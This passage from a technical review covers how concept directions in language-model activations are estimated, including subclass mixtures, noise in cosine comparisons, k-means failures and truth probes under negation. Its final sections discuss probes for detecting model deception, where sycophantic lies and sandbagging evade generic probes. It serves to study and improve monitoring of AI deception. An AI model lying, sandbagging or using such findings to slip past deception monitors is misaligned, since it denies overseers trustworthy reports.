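½[Φ(−(2p − 1)s) + pΦ(−(3 − 2p)s) + (1 − p)Φ((2p + 1)s)], with s = |μ|/σ

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The three terms are the errors on favourable reviews, common unfavourable ones and rare unfavourable ones. As the clouds move apart, the first two vanish and the last tends to (1 − p)/2. The linear rule ends up misclassifying the whole rare subclass, however well separated the clouds are and however many dimensions the space has. The mixture rule's error tends to zero. For p = 0.9:

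| Distance between neighbouring clouds | Linear rule's error | Mixture rule's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| 8 standard deviations | 5.0% | below 0.01% |

All three means lie on one line, so the mixture rule needs only one axis here. Like the quadratic rule in the ±6 example, it has a threshold on each side of the negatives, which amounts to running two probes in opposite directions.

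Simulations in 50 dimensions with 7,000 training examples agreed with the formula for the linear rule, and the mixture rule's error was below its theoretical upper bound. Bolatov and colleagues also reduced the rare subclass in the training data to as little as one in 2,000 unfavourable examples, and the mixture rule kept its advantage on test data with the original subclass proportions. However, their mixture rule assumes that the rare subclass lies at exactly 3μ, so the other clouds are enough to determine its position. A researcher looking for an unknown kind of toxic comment would not have that information.

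The next experiment used far more Gaussians than needed, up to 71 per class for only 300 examples, and this time used EM to find the clouds. The fitted rules classified the training data perfectly in almost every case, and generalised better when the two classes had similar numbers of Gaussians than when the numbers were very different. In a two-dimensional version with 30 Gaussians per class, the boundary was still close to the best one. Using too many subclasses therefore need not ruin detection, although the individual Gaussians would no longer correspond to real groups.

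Bolatov and colleagues tested the idea on real reviews using DistilBERT, a small language model. They compared a linear classifier on the model's frozen final-layer activations with the whole network fine-tuned on the task. The linear classifier always made more errors. The gap shrank slightly when they removed the training examples that the network had to memorise, which they treat as members of rare subclasses. These results fit the theory, but fine-tuning also changes the network's activations, which would improve accuracy even if each class had a single mode.

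### Mixtures of local Gaussians in language models

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures at a much larger scale. They used 100 million activations from ordinary text for each mixture, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and divided them into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Unlike mixture discriminant analysis, their method uses no class labels. It also lets each region have a shape of its own, with covariance

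Σ_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ

The ten columns of the matrix W_k span the main directions of variation in region k, and Ψ is a diagonal noise covariance shared by all the regions. For Llama, W_k has 40,960 entries, about 200 times fewer than a full covariance matrix. This model is called a mixture of factor analysers. It splits an activation into its region's mean, or centroid, and an offset within the region.

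Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. In a language model's judgements of 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 Gaussians, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared a theme with all three. For example, happiness, surprise and other emotions had neighbouring regions. A concept with a single English name can therefore span several centroids. This doesn't show that there are gaps between them, because a mixture with thousands of Gaussians would also divide a continuous cloud into adjacent pieces.

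A more informative experiment, by Shafran and colleagues, separated centroids from variation within regions. They used labelled examples to select the parts of the mixture that carried a given variable, then tested whether intervening on those parts changed the model's answers as intended. The four variables were a place's continent, its language, its country, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in Gemma-2-2B, with principal component analysis (PCA) as a comparison that uses no regions.

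| Variable | PCA | Centroids only | Centroids and within-region variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70% | 86% | 86% |
| Language | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| Country | 53% | 59% | 60% |
| Answer position | 78% | 39% | 80% |

Knowing the region was enough for facts about places. For answer position, using only the centroids halved the accuracy, so most of the information lay in how activations varied within regions. PCA did nearly as well as the full mixture on that variable, and slightly better on Llama (74% versus 71%). Dividing the space into regions apparently adds little for this kind of variable.

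The two results support estimating different directions. If a concept determines which region an activation falls in, the subclass offsets of mixture discriminant analysis are the natural vectors to estimate. If it shifts activations within every region, both classes may be multimodal and still differ by much the same vector everywhere. The mean difference δ then works well as long as both classes have the same mix of regions, because the region means cancel in the subtraction. If the mix differs, part of δ will reflect differences between regions rather than the concept. Clusters in the positive class alone therefore don't justify estimating several directions, and checking whether the negative class forms the same clusters is worthwhile.

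Shafran and colleagues also steered with the centroids, replacing an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ_k. This moves x towards the fixed point μ_k, so the displacement depends on x, whereas the usual edit adds the same vector to every activation. They scored the resulting text on fluency and on how well it expressed the concept. In most settings, centroids scored higher than both mean differences and the features of sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into a large set of learned directions. Centroids roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Using more regions did not consistently improve scores, and prompting the model worked better than steering with centroids.

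The comparison gives only moderate support for steering towards subclass means. The centroids came from 100 million activations, while each mean difference came from 72 examples with the concept and 72 without. The target concepts also differed. Each centroid's target was a description of its own region, while the targets for the mean differences were concepts taken from the autoencoders. A region where the model's activations often fall may be an easier target. A cleaner test would compare the centroid edit with the mean difference on several known subclasses of one labelled concept, using the same examples for both.

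## Telling real subclasses from sampling noise

The evidence for subclasses is often indirect. Directions estimated from two kinds of toxic comment may have a low cosine similarity, or a clustering algorithm may divide the toxic class into groups. With a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions, sampling noise can produce either result even when the class has a single mode.

### The cosine between two estimates of one direction

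Suppose we estimate δ from n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, and both classes have covariance Σ. The estimate equals δ plus an error whose expected squared length is tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances along all the axes. If we repeat this with new examples, the two errors are independent, so the inner product of the two estimates still averages |δ|². The errors do make each estimate longer. The expected cosine is therefore about

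|δ|² / (|δ|² + tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

With 32 examples per class and tr(Σ) = 16|δ|², the expected cosine between two independent estimates is 0.5, so they would be about 60 degrees apart even though they estimate the same vector. Collecting more negatives alone removes only part of this noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, with the positives fixed, the variance of the mean difference falls in proportion to 1/n₀. With 32 positives and unlimited negatives, the expected cosine rises only to 0.67.

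Using the same 32 negatives for both estimates raises the expected cosine to 0.75, because both then share the error in the negative mean. It also makes different concepts look more alike, raising the expected cosine between two orthogonal offsets of this length from zero to 0.25. Comparisons between directions for several categories of refusal need to allow for this when the directions are all estimated against one set of harmless prompts.

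*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derives the same formula for round clouds, and simulations agreed with it to within 0.0015. Varshney then measured the noise in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Across six layers, tr(Σ) was only 0.4 to 1.4 times |δ|², and directions estimated from two halves of the data had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 with each other. At that noise level, even 32 prompts per class would give a cosine of at least 0.92. Noise is therefore a minor problem for this concept, though it is a serious one for some others.

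The formula uses the length of δ, which the estimate of δ overstates. Subtracting tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) from the estimate's squared length corrects most of the bias. In one of Varshney's simulations, with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class, when the true lengths were 3.0 and 0.5 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimates were 5.0 and 4.0, and the corrected estimates were 2.99 and 0.44.

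Two directions can also differ by more than noise even when their cosine is high. Varshney recomputed the refusal direction after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, and its cosine with the original was 0.965. But within the rounded model, directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across random splits, so the direction had moved by more than noise alone would move it.

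### Measuring the ceiling

The expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction is a ceiling for judging other cosines. We can measure it by splitting the data in half, estimating the direction from each half and taking the cosine r between the two estimates. Each estimate uses only half the data, so the ceiling for the full sample is higher, at g = 2r/(1 + r). If two datasets have the same true direction and ceilings g_a and g_b, their estimated directions should have a cosine of about √(g_a g_b).

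*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment directions in four models, with about 30 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each half. Agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. For the model with the lowest Yoruba figure, the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.4 on the cosine between the English and Yoruba directions. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore not be evidence that the model represents sentiment differently in the two languages. A logistic regression probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly, so above-chance accuracy does not guarantee a reproducible direction.

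Said and colleagues kept all messages on a topic in the same half, because splitting a topic across halves would let its peculiarities enter both estimates and raise their agreement. They also found that a reproducible direction may track something other than the intended concept. One Yoruba direction had a split-half agreement of 0.94, but its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997.

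*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares cosines with this kind of ceiling in a speech model, using different speakers for the two halves. The cosine between the two halves' anger directions was 0.65, and the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60, so there is little evidence that anger and surprise have different directions. For sadness, the cosine between halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. When all the directions came from the same speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the speakers' voices.

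### When to estimate subclasses separately

Even real subclasses may be too small to estimate separately. Suppose that we know which subclass each positive belongs to, that n positives are divided equally among K subclasses, and that there are enough negatives to ignore the error in their mean. Let Σ now be the covariance within subclasses. If we estimate the mean of subclass k from its own n/K examples, the expected squared error is K·tr(Σ)/n. If we use the average of the whole class instead, the error is |μ_k − μ₊|² + tr(Σ)/n. The separate estimate is therefore more accurate when

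|μ_k − μ₊| > √((K − 1)tr(Σ)/n)

With 4,000 dimensions of variance 1 and four subclasses, the threshold is 5.5 for 400 positives and 1.7 for 4,000. The threshold is higher for a rare subclass, because (1 − p)/p replaces K − 1 when the subclass makes up a share p of the class. To exceed the threshold, a 1% subclass among 4,000 positives must lie almost 10 standard deviations from the class mean.

Partial pooling is a middle course. It moves each subclass average part of the way towards the class average:

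μ̃_k = μ̂₊ + λ(μ̂_k − μ̂₊), with λ = D²/(D² + (K − 1)tr(Σ)/n)

Hats mark sample averages, and D is the true distance |μ_k − μ₊|. We can estimate D² by averaging the squared distances between the subclass averages and the class average, then subtracting the amount expected from sampling noise, (K − 1)tr(Σ)/n. At the threshold, λ is one half.

The table shows the three estimates for the earlier example of four equal subclasses with orthogonal offsets of length 6, using 400 positives in 4,000 dimensions. Each subclass mean is 5.2 from the class mean, just below the threshold.

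| Estimate | Expected squared error | Cosine with the subclass's true offset |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 37 | 0.34 |
| Separate | 40 | 0.69 |
| Partially pooled | 24 | 0.64 |

Partial pooling has by far the smallest error. The threshold has a limit, though, because the separate estimate has a larger error than the pooled one but a much more accurate direction, as the cosines show. The pooled vector's error is smaller only because the vector is shorter, and length is irrelevant to a probe. When the offsets are orthogonal, examples of one subclass carry no information about the direction of another, and the separate estimate's cosine is √K times the pooled one's at any sample size.

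Pooling improves the direction when the subclasses share most of their offset. For example, if every offset consisted of a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 3, the pooled estimate would have a cosine of 0.91 with each true offset, compared with 0.86 for a separate estimate. So the threshold is a reasonable guide to direction for closely related subclasses, but it favours pooling too strongly for unrelated ones.

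### Why k-means always finds clusters

All of this assumes known subclass labels. Without them, researchers often use k-means, which divides even a single group because splitting reduces the squared distances between examples and their cluster centres. For example, the best two-way split of a one-dimensional standard Gaussian puts the centres at −0.8 and 0.8. Each half has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the centres are about 2.6 within-cluster standard deviations apart, which could easily pass for two real groups.

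High dimensions make this worse. If we randomly split 128 examples from a round Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions into two halves, the halves' averages lie about 11 standard deviations apart. Projecting the same examples onto the line between the averages gives two well-separated peaks, but new examples from the same Gaussian form a single peak. An ordinary significance test for a difference between cluster means is therefore worthless on the data that produced the clusters.

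Lloyd's algorithm, the usual algorithm for k-means, may also fail to improve on its starting point. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, recomputes the centres and repeats. But each example pulls its own cluster's centre towards itself. With the two random halves above, the expected squared distance from an example is 4,032 to its own centre and 4,160 to the other, so nearly every example stays in the half where it started.

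*The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens even with two real clusters, if the noise and the number of dimensions are large enough. k-means then leaves almost every starting partition unchanged, as *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2025) also states. Hartigan's version of k-means moves one data point at a time and rescales the distances to remove the bias, which makes both distances in the example 4,096. Lederman and colleagues prove that it finds the correct clusters under suitable conditions, and in their simulations it performed about as well as methods that need more computation. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than others, so the problem should be milder for them than for data that varies equally in every direction.

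A better algorithm still returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, and those clusters can be wrong even when the number is right. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (Qian, Zhang and Chen, 2020) shows that with three or more well-separated clusters, k-means can settle with two centres in one cluster and a single centre between two others. If each cluster is a subclass, this error would split one subclass across two concept directions and average two others into one. Running the algorithm from many starting points and keeping the best fit reduces the risk.

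### Checks on the number of subclasses

**Held-out likelihood** compares models on examples that played no part in fitting them. We fit a single Gaussian and a mixture to part of the data, then compare the average log density that each gives to the rest. Suppose the class has two equal groups, D within-group standard deviations apart. A single Gaussian has to stretch to a variance of 1 + D²/4 along the line between them. If the groups barely overlap, the mixture gains

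½ log(1 + D²/4) − log 2

per example, or 0.46 for D = 6. If the class is really one elongated Gaussian, the mixture usually does slightly worse on held-out examples. This check can therefore separate two cases that have the same mean and covariance.

**The Bayesian information criterion (BIC)** uses all the data for fitting and penalizes extra parameters. In d dimensions, adding a subclass with the same covariance adds d + 1 parameters, so BIC favors the addition only if twice the gain in total log-likelihood exceeds (d + 1) log n. With 128 examples and D = 6, twice the real gain is 117. The penalty is 53 in 10 dimensions but 247 in 50, so BIC would probably miss this split unless we first reduced the activations to a few dimensions.

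**Cluster significance tests** ask whether a single Gaussian could produce clusters as tight as the observed ones. SigClust, which Yufeng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, works as follows:

1. Divide the data into two clusters and compute the share of the total variation that remains within them.
2. Estimate the variances of a single Gaussian along its principal axes.
3. Simulate many datasets from that Gaussian and cluster each one in the same way.
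4. Count how often the simulated share is as low as the real one.

In one dimension, this share is about 0.36 for a single Gaussian and 0.10 for two groups six standard deviations apart. It is 0.25 for points spread evenly along a line segment, so with enough data the test would reject a single Gaussian even though the segment has no gap. Held-out likelihood can mislead in the same way, because a mixture can fit a curved or skewed cloud better than one Gaussian can. A more direct test for separate groups is to project held-out examples onto the line between two estimated centres and look for a gap.

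**Stability** means separate samples give similar clusters. Unstable clusters are a good reason to reject a division. A round cloud, for example, usually fails this check because nothing determines where k-means should cut it. But stability is only weak evidence for a division. An elongated cloud with no subclasses can also pass, because k-means will cut it across its longest axis every time.

### How much data it takes to find a subclass

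Random-matrix theory sets a limit on finding subclasses through principal components. Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, consider round clouds with N examples in P dimensions. Let ℓ be the variance that differences between the cluster means add in some direction, divided by the variance within clusters. If ℓ is below √(P/N), the leading principal components contain essentially no information about that direction. Above the limit, the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is

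(ℓ² − c) / (ℓ(ℓ + c)), with c = P/N

In the example with four orthogonal offsets, ℓ is 9. In 4,000 dimensions, the subclasses become detectable at about 50 positives. The estimated directions have a cosine of 0.64 with the space of true differences between subclasses at 400 positives, and 0.94 at 4,000.

Rare subclasses take far more data to detect. A subclass with share p, at distance D from the rest, adds a variance of p(1 − p)D². At a distance of 6, detecting a 10% subclass takes about 380 positives, but detecting a 1% subclass takes about 31,500, including 315 from the subclass itself. A few dozen examples with reliable subclass labels may be more useful than thousands without them.

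Noise can also hide differences between subclasses. Boudjemaa and colleagues study whitening, which rescales the space so that the means of different subclasses become orthogonal. When only one of two relevant directions is above the limit, the whitened means of two distinct subclasses become parallel instead, so a high cosine between them is not evidence that the subclasses share a direction.

### Agreement among difference vectors

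With matched pairs, the average cosine between the pairs' difference vectors and δ also measures how well one direction describes a concept. Using 250 pairs for each of the 36 behaviours, Braun found that a higher average predicts more reliable steering. In tests on 500 new prompts per behaviour, steering backfired on 3% to 50% of prompts, depending on the behaviour.

Low agreement makes the estimate of δ noisier, but that probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Individual differences were about twice as long as δ for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. At four times the length, the noise in each difference has a squared length of about 15|δ|². Averaging 250 pairs reduces this to 0.06|δ|², so two independent estimates would have a cosine of about 0.94. The estimate of δ is therefore fairly accurate, even though it describes individual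 pairs poorly.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that with only 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same type of prompt varied enough to obscure real differences between types. It also reports that vectors from 100 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs, but this overstates their reliability because the 500 included the 100. A cosine of exactly 0.9 in that test corresponds to only about 0.76 between vectors from two independent sets of 100.

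Even when noise is low, a low cosine between two vectors need not mean that they represent different concepts. Braun reports cosines as low as 0.07 between vectors trained on the same questions with seven different types of prompt. No type steered consistently better than the others, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy with the rest. The vectors may share a component that affects the behaviour and differ in components that reflect the format of the prompt.

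Agreement helps to predict which behaviours will respond to steering, but raising it doesn't necessarily improve the steering. Adding instructions to the prompts raised agreement so much that vectors from only 10 pairs were nearly identical to the full-data vector for most behaviours, but steering didn't become reliably better.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor of the steering effect was a signal-to-noise ratio, |δ|²/(tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋)), which correlated with it at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. This ratio also determines the noise ceiling. If the ratio is s and each class has n unpaired examples, the expected cosine between two estimates of δ is ns/(1 + ns).

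Bhattarai and Alhanai then built artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well δ recovered that direction, and they suggest that this explains why the ratio predicts steering. But the artificial data had no subclasses, and sampling noise was the main obstacle to recovery, so the experiment can't show whether noise or subclasses cause failures in real models.

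Neither agreement nor the signal-to-noise ratio detects subclasses well. In the example with four orthogonal offsets, differences between subclass means add only 27 to a total variance of 4,000, less than 1%, so a single cloud with the same δ would have almost the same ratio. A single peak in the lengths of the difference vectors doesn't rule out subclasses either, because subclasses with equally long offsets in different directions would also produce one. Braun notes a single peak for every behaviour and concludes that complex multimodal distributions are not the cause of unreliable steering.

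### GRACE and the cost of searching

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, separate two sources of disagreement. They studied 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and a fondness for nautical language, in three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gives 500 difference vectors. Their workflow, GRACE, uses two measures:

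- **Alignment** is the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors.
- **Granularity** is the average cosine between vectors for the same question, divided by the alignment. It is high when different instructions agree on a direction within each question but the direction changes from one question to another.

Independent noise lowers both averages in the same proportion, so it doesn't change granularity, which makes granularity a better sign of real structure than alignment is. If each question belonged to one of four equal subclasses with orthogonal offsets, and the instructions agreed perfectly, granularity would be about 4. The highest value for any concept and model was 1.30, which suggests that these concepts don't divide into unrelated directions by question. This is not conclusive, because disagreement between instructions also lowers granularity. Two vectors for the same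 question always come from different instructions, while a fifth of the pairs from different questions share an instruction. Half of the concepts in Gemma 3 27B had granularity below 1.

Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and steering strength for each concept. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by averaging a language model's ratings of how strongly the text expressed the concept and how coherent it was. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best scores. It had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score. The correlation between granularity and the best score, calculated from the scores listed in the paper, is −0.52 for Gemma 2 2B, −0.46 for Llama and only −0.17 for Gemma 3 27B.

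Alignment was more useful for deciding where to steer. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the average number of trials needed from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the best score. But it noticeably reduced the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model.

### A missing direction or a hard search

Braun reads low agreement as a sign that one direction can't represent the behaviour well. Robertson and colleagues argue that a usable single direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, and that researchers who test only a fixed layer and strength wrongly conclude that there isn't one. Braun used the same layer for all 36 behaviours, so some of the failures could be due to too narrow a search.

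The evidence for a usable direction is strong in one model and mixed in the other two. A single vector reached a score of 80 for 17 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, 10 in Llama and 7 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 3 27B, it also beat the average result of the five written instructions for half the concepts. But the best score for "evil" was 60 in Llama and 55 in Gemma 2 2B. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept would score 50, so the search found little for "evil" in those two models.

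The GRACE analysis also contains evidence for Braun's reading. Robertson and colleagues divided the variation around the average direction into parts due to the question (42%), the instruction (16%) and the particular combination of the two (42%). They infer that no single vector works for every context. The question's share is probably somewhat too high, because each question's average comes from only five instructions. If the combination part is pure noise, about 10 of the question's 42 points are noise too, which still leaves nearly a third of the variation due to the question.

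They also steered along the main axis on which questions differed, and scores fell by an average of 19 points across eight concepts. This shows that the axis is not a substitute for δ. Subclasses could still exist, because a subclass offset would be δ plus or minus some amount of that axis, and they did not test such combinations.

Average scores can't settle the question either. A score of 80 could combine perfect coherence with an average concept rating of 60, and steering could get that rating while failing completely on two questions in five. Braun counted failures on individual prompts. We would expect such failures if one direction worked for some subclasses but not others.

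For a style with a single definition, such as nautical language, it seems sensible to search over layers and strengths before concluding that one direction is not enough. The case for doing this is weaker for labels such as toxicity, which cover several different acts and which GRACE did not test. For such labels, a fair comparison would use the same amount of search for a single direction as for separate subclass directions, then score both on new examples from each subclass.

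## One probe or several for detecting falsehood and deception

Pooling different kinds of examples sometimes improves a direction. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained mean-difference probes on true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France." When they added negated statements about cities to the training data, the probes generalised better to other topics, mostly because they worked on other negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines these results. On negated statements about Spanish words, the pooled probes were 96% accurate in Llama 2 13B and 99% accurate in the 70B model. A classifier given only the wording scored 50%.

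### Why negation can reverse a truth probe

A truth probe trained without pooling can do much worse than chance. A probe trained on "x is larger than y" classified 7% of "x is smaller than y" statements correctly in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. The 13B probe did little better than the wording-only classifier, which got every statement wrong because a pair of numbers that makes one sentence true makes the other false.

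Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes pick up two features at once. One tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while the other tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Close association between words would behave like the second feature, because "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not". In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave to its text was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

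Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, split the signal into a general truth direction t_G and a direction t_P that flips with negation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. We can then write an activation as

x = μ + p·c + τ·t_G + τp·t_P + noise

where c is the effect of negation itself, whatever the statement's truth. The mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The inner product of these two vectors is

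4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore works on negated ones if t_G is longer than t_P, swaps true and false if t_G is shorter, and gives no information if the two are equally long. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in the 13B model, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then roughly at right angles, and finally aligned.

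Now pool the two kinds. If p averages a₊ among the true statements and a₋ among the false ones, the mean difference is

δ = 2t_G + (a₊ + a₋)·t_P + (a₊ − a₋)·c

When half the statements in each class are affirmative, both averages are zero and only 2t_G remains. The balance has to hold within each class. If all the true statements were affirmative and all the false ones negated, t_P would still cancel, but δ would contain 2c and the probe would partly detect negation.

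Suppose t_G = (1.5, 0), t_P = (0, 2), c = 0 and the noise has standard deviation 1. The affirmative probe points along (3, 4). It separates true from false affirmative statements by 5 standard deviations, but its AUC on negated statements is 0.16. Balanced pooling gives (3, 0), with an AUC of 0.98 on both kinds. With less balanced pooling, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones until negated statements make up 22% of each class. At a 1% false-positive rate, balanced pooling lowers the share of true affirmative statements detected from 99.6% to 75%.

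Balancing works here because both classes contain the same two kinds of statement. It would not help in the toxicity example, where only the positive class had subclasses.

### Truth directions across layers, topics and prompts

Those experiments are now old, and Bürger and colleagues analysed only one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Its AUC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

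The algebra predicts this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.10. By layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing. If a probe's predictions reverse on negated statements, a researcher can therefore try a later layer before estimating a second direction.

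Other differences between statements persisted in later layers. In one task, each sentence stated how many of five listed cities were in a certain country, and the probe had to detect whether the number was right. A probe trained on these sentences had an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on them. Poulis and colleagues think the model can handle two cities by comparing them directly, without counting. The topic mattered less. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities.

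The prompt also affected the direction. For simple facts, directions from bare statements were almost orthogonal to those from the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?", but differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth directions with and without added context in four models and found that they were roughly orthogonal in early layers but converged in the middle ones.

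Model capability may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones, across six topics and several Llama models. It reports more consistent truth directions in more capable models, but it counts any AUC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, a lower standard than a monitor would need.

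### Lies that truth probes miss

The examples so far are statements that someone else wrote. A lie detector has to judge what the model itself produces. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained logistic regression probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. On two kinds of lie, however, the probes had an AUC of only about 0.55:

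- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answered a science question on its own. It then saw the question again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a different answer, and switched to that answer.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as a lie, because it went against what the user expected.

Both labels are questionable. A model that defers to a supposed expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer rather than lied. In the expectation-inverted data, the literally true examples are labeled dishonest, so a good truth probe should fail. A probe trained on those data had an AUC of 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, the same kind of reversal as with negation.

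Even so, one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so pooling examples is different from averaging offsets. A pooled mean difference would have lost part of the truth signal, because truth correlates positively with honesty in most of the datasets and negatively in one. Logistic regression can instead weight the features that separate lies from honest answers in all of them, much as the Fisher direction recovered most of the rare subclass in the 90/10 example.

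Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. They measured the similarity of two probes w_A and w_B by

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It ignores disagreement along directions in which the activations barely vary, and their 8,192-dimensional activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Near-orthogonal directions, like those that Poulis and colleagues found for different prompts, can therefore still give similar scores. The measure is more useful for diagnosis than for forecasting, because computing it requires a probe trained on the target domain.

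Ying and colleagues also found more than one general direction. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. Repeating this gave five orthogonal directions that each worked across the domains. After removing these and the directions that several domains shared, they still found directions that worked for one domain and were near chance on the others. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) likewise identifies a subspace of several directions that each help a model tell true propositions from false ones.

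The directions that worked best for detection were not the ones that worked best for steering. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over an incorrect one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds by about 5% and 7%. Testing on factual questions also gives an advantage to directions learned from facts, and the sycophancy direction lowered the log-odds even more than the general one did.

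### Targeted deception probes

If deception consists of different acts, a separate probe for each might work better. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a paper first posted in February 2026, tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They built each probe as follows:

1. Take a set of simple factual statements, and write a pair of system prompts, one honest and one deceptive.
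2. Feed the model each statement as its own response, once under each prompt.
3. Record the activations at layer 20, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train logistic regression to tell which prompt the model had received.

The generic probe used prompts about being an honest or a deceptive person. The targeted probes used prompts for 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy, including bluffing, concealment, white lies and giving a convenient answer under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Some of the datasets came from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie, and another involved sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The table shows AUCs for five of the datasets and the average over all ten.

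| Dataset | Generic probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK: disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK: known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The generic probe's AUC of 0.374 on known facts means it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its sign would give 0.626, so the targeted probe's advantage in information is smaller than the gap between the AUCs in the table. In one example of how a reversal could arise, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and told the truth about a safety problem, and the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest this probe may respond to departures from the behaviour a role calls for.

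They chose the best targeted probe for each dataset on the test data, and describe the average gain of 0.108 as a post-hoc ceiling. The known-facts dataset has 84 honest and 125 dishonest responses, so an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. With 16 independent, equally good probes, the best would beat their true AUC by about 0.07 through luck. On the smallest dataset, with 27 responses of each kind, the gain from luck would be 0.14. The targeted probes' scores are correlated, which reduces this effect. Luck could still explain a good part of the smaller gains, but not a gain of 0.32.

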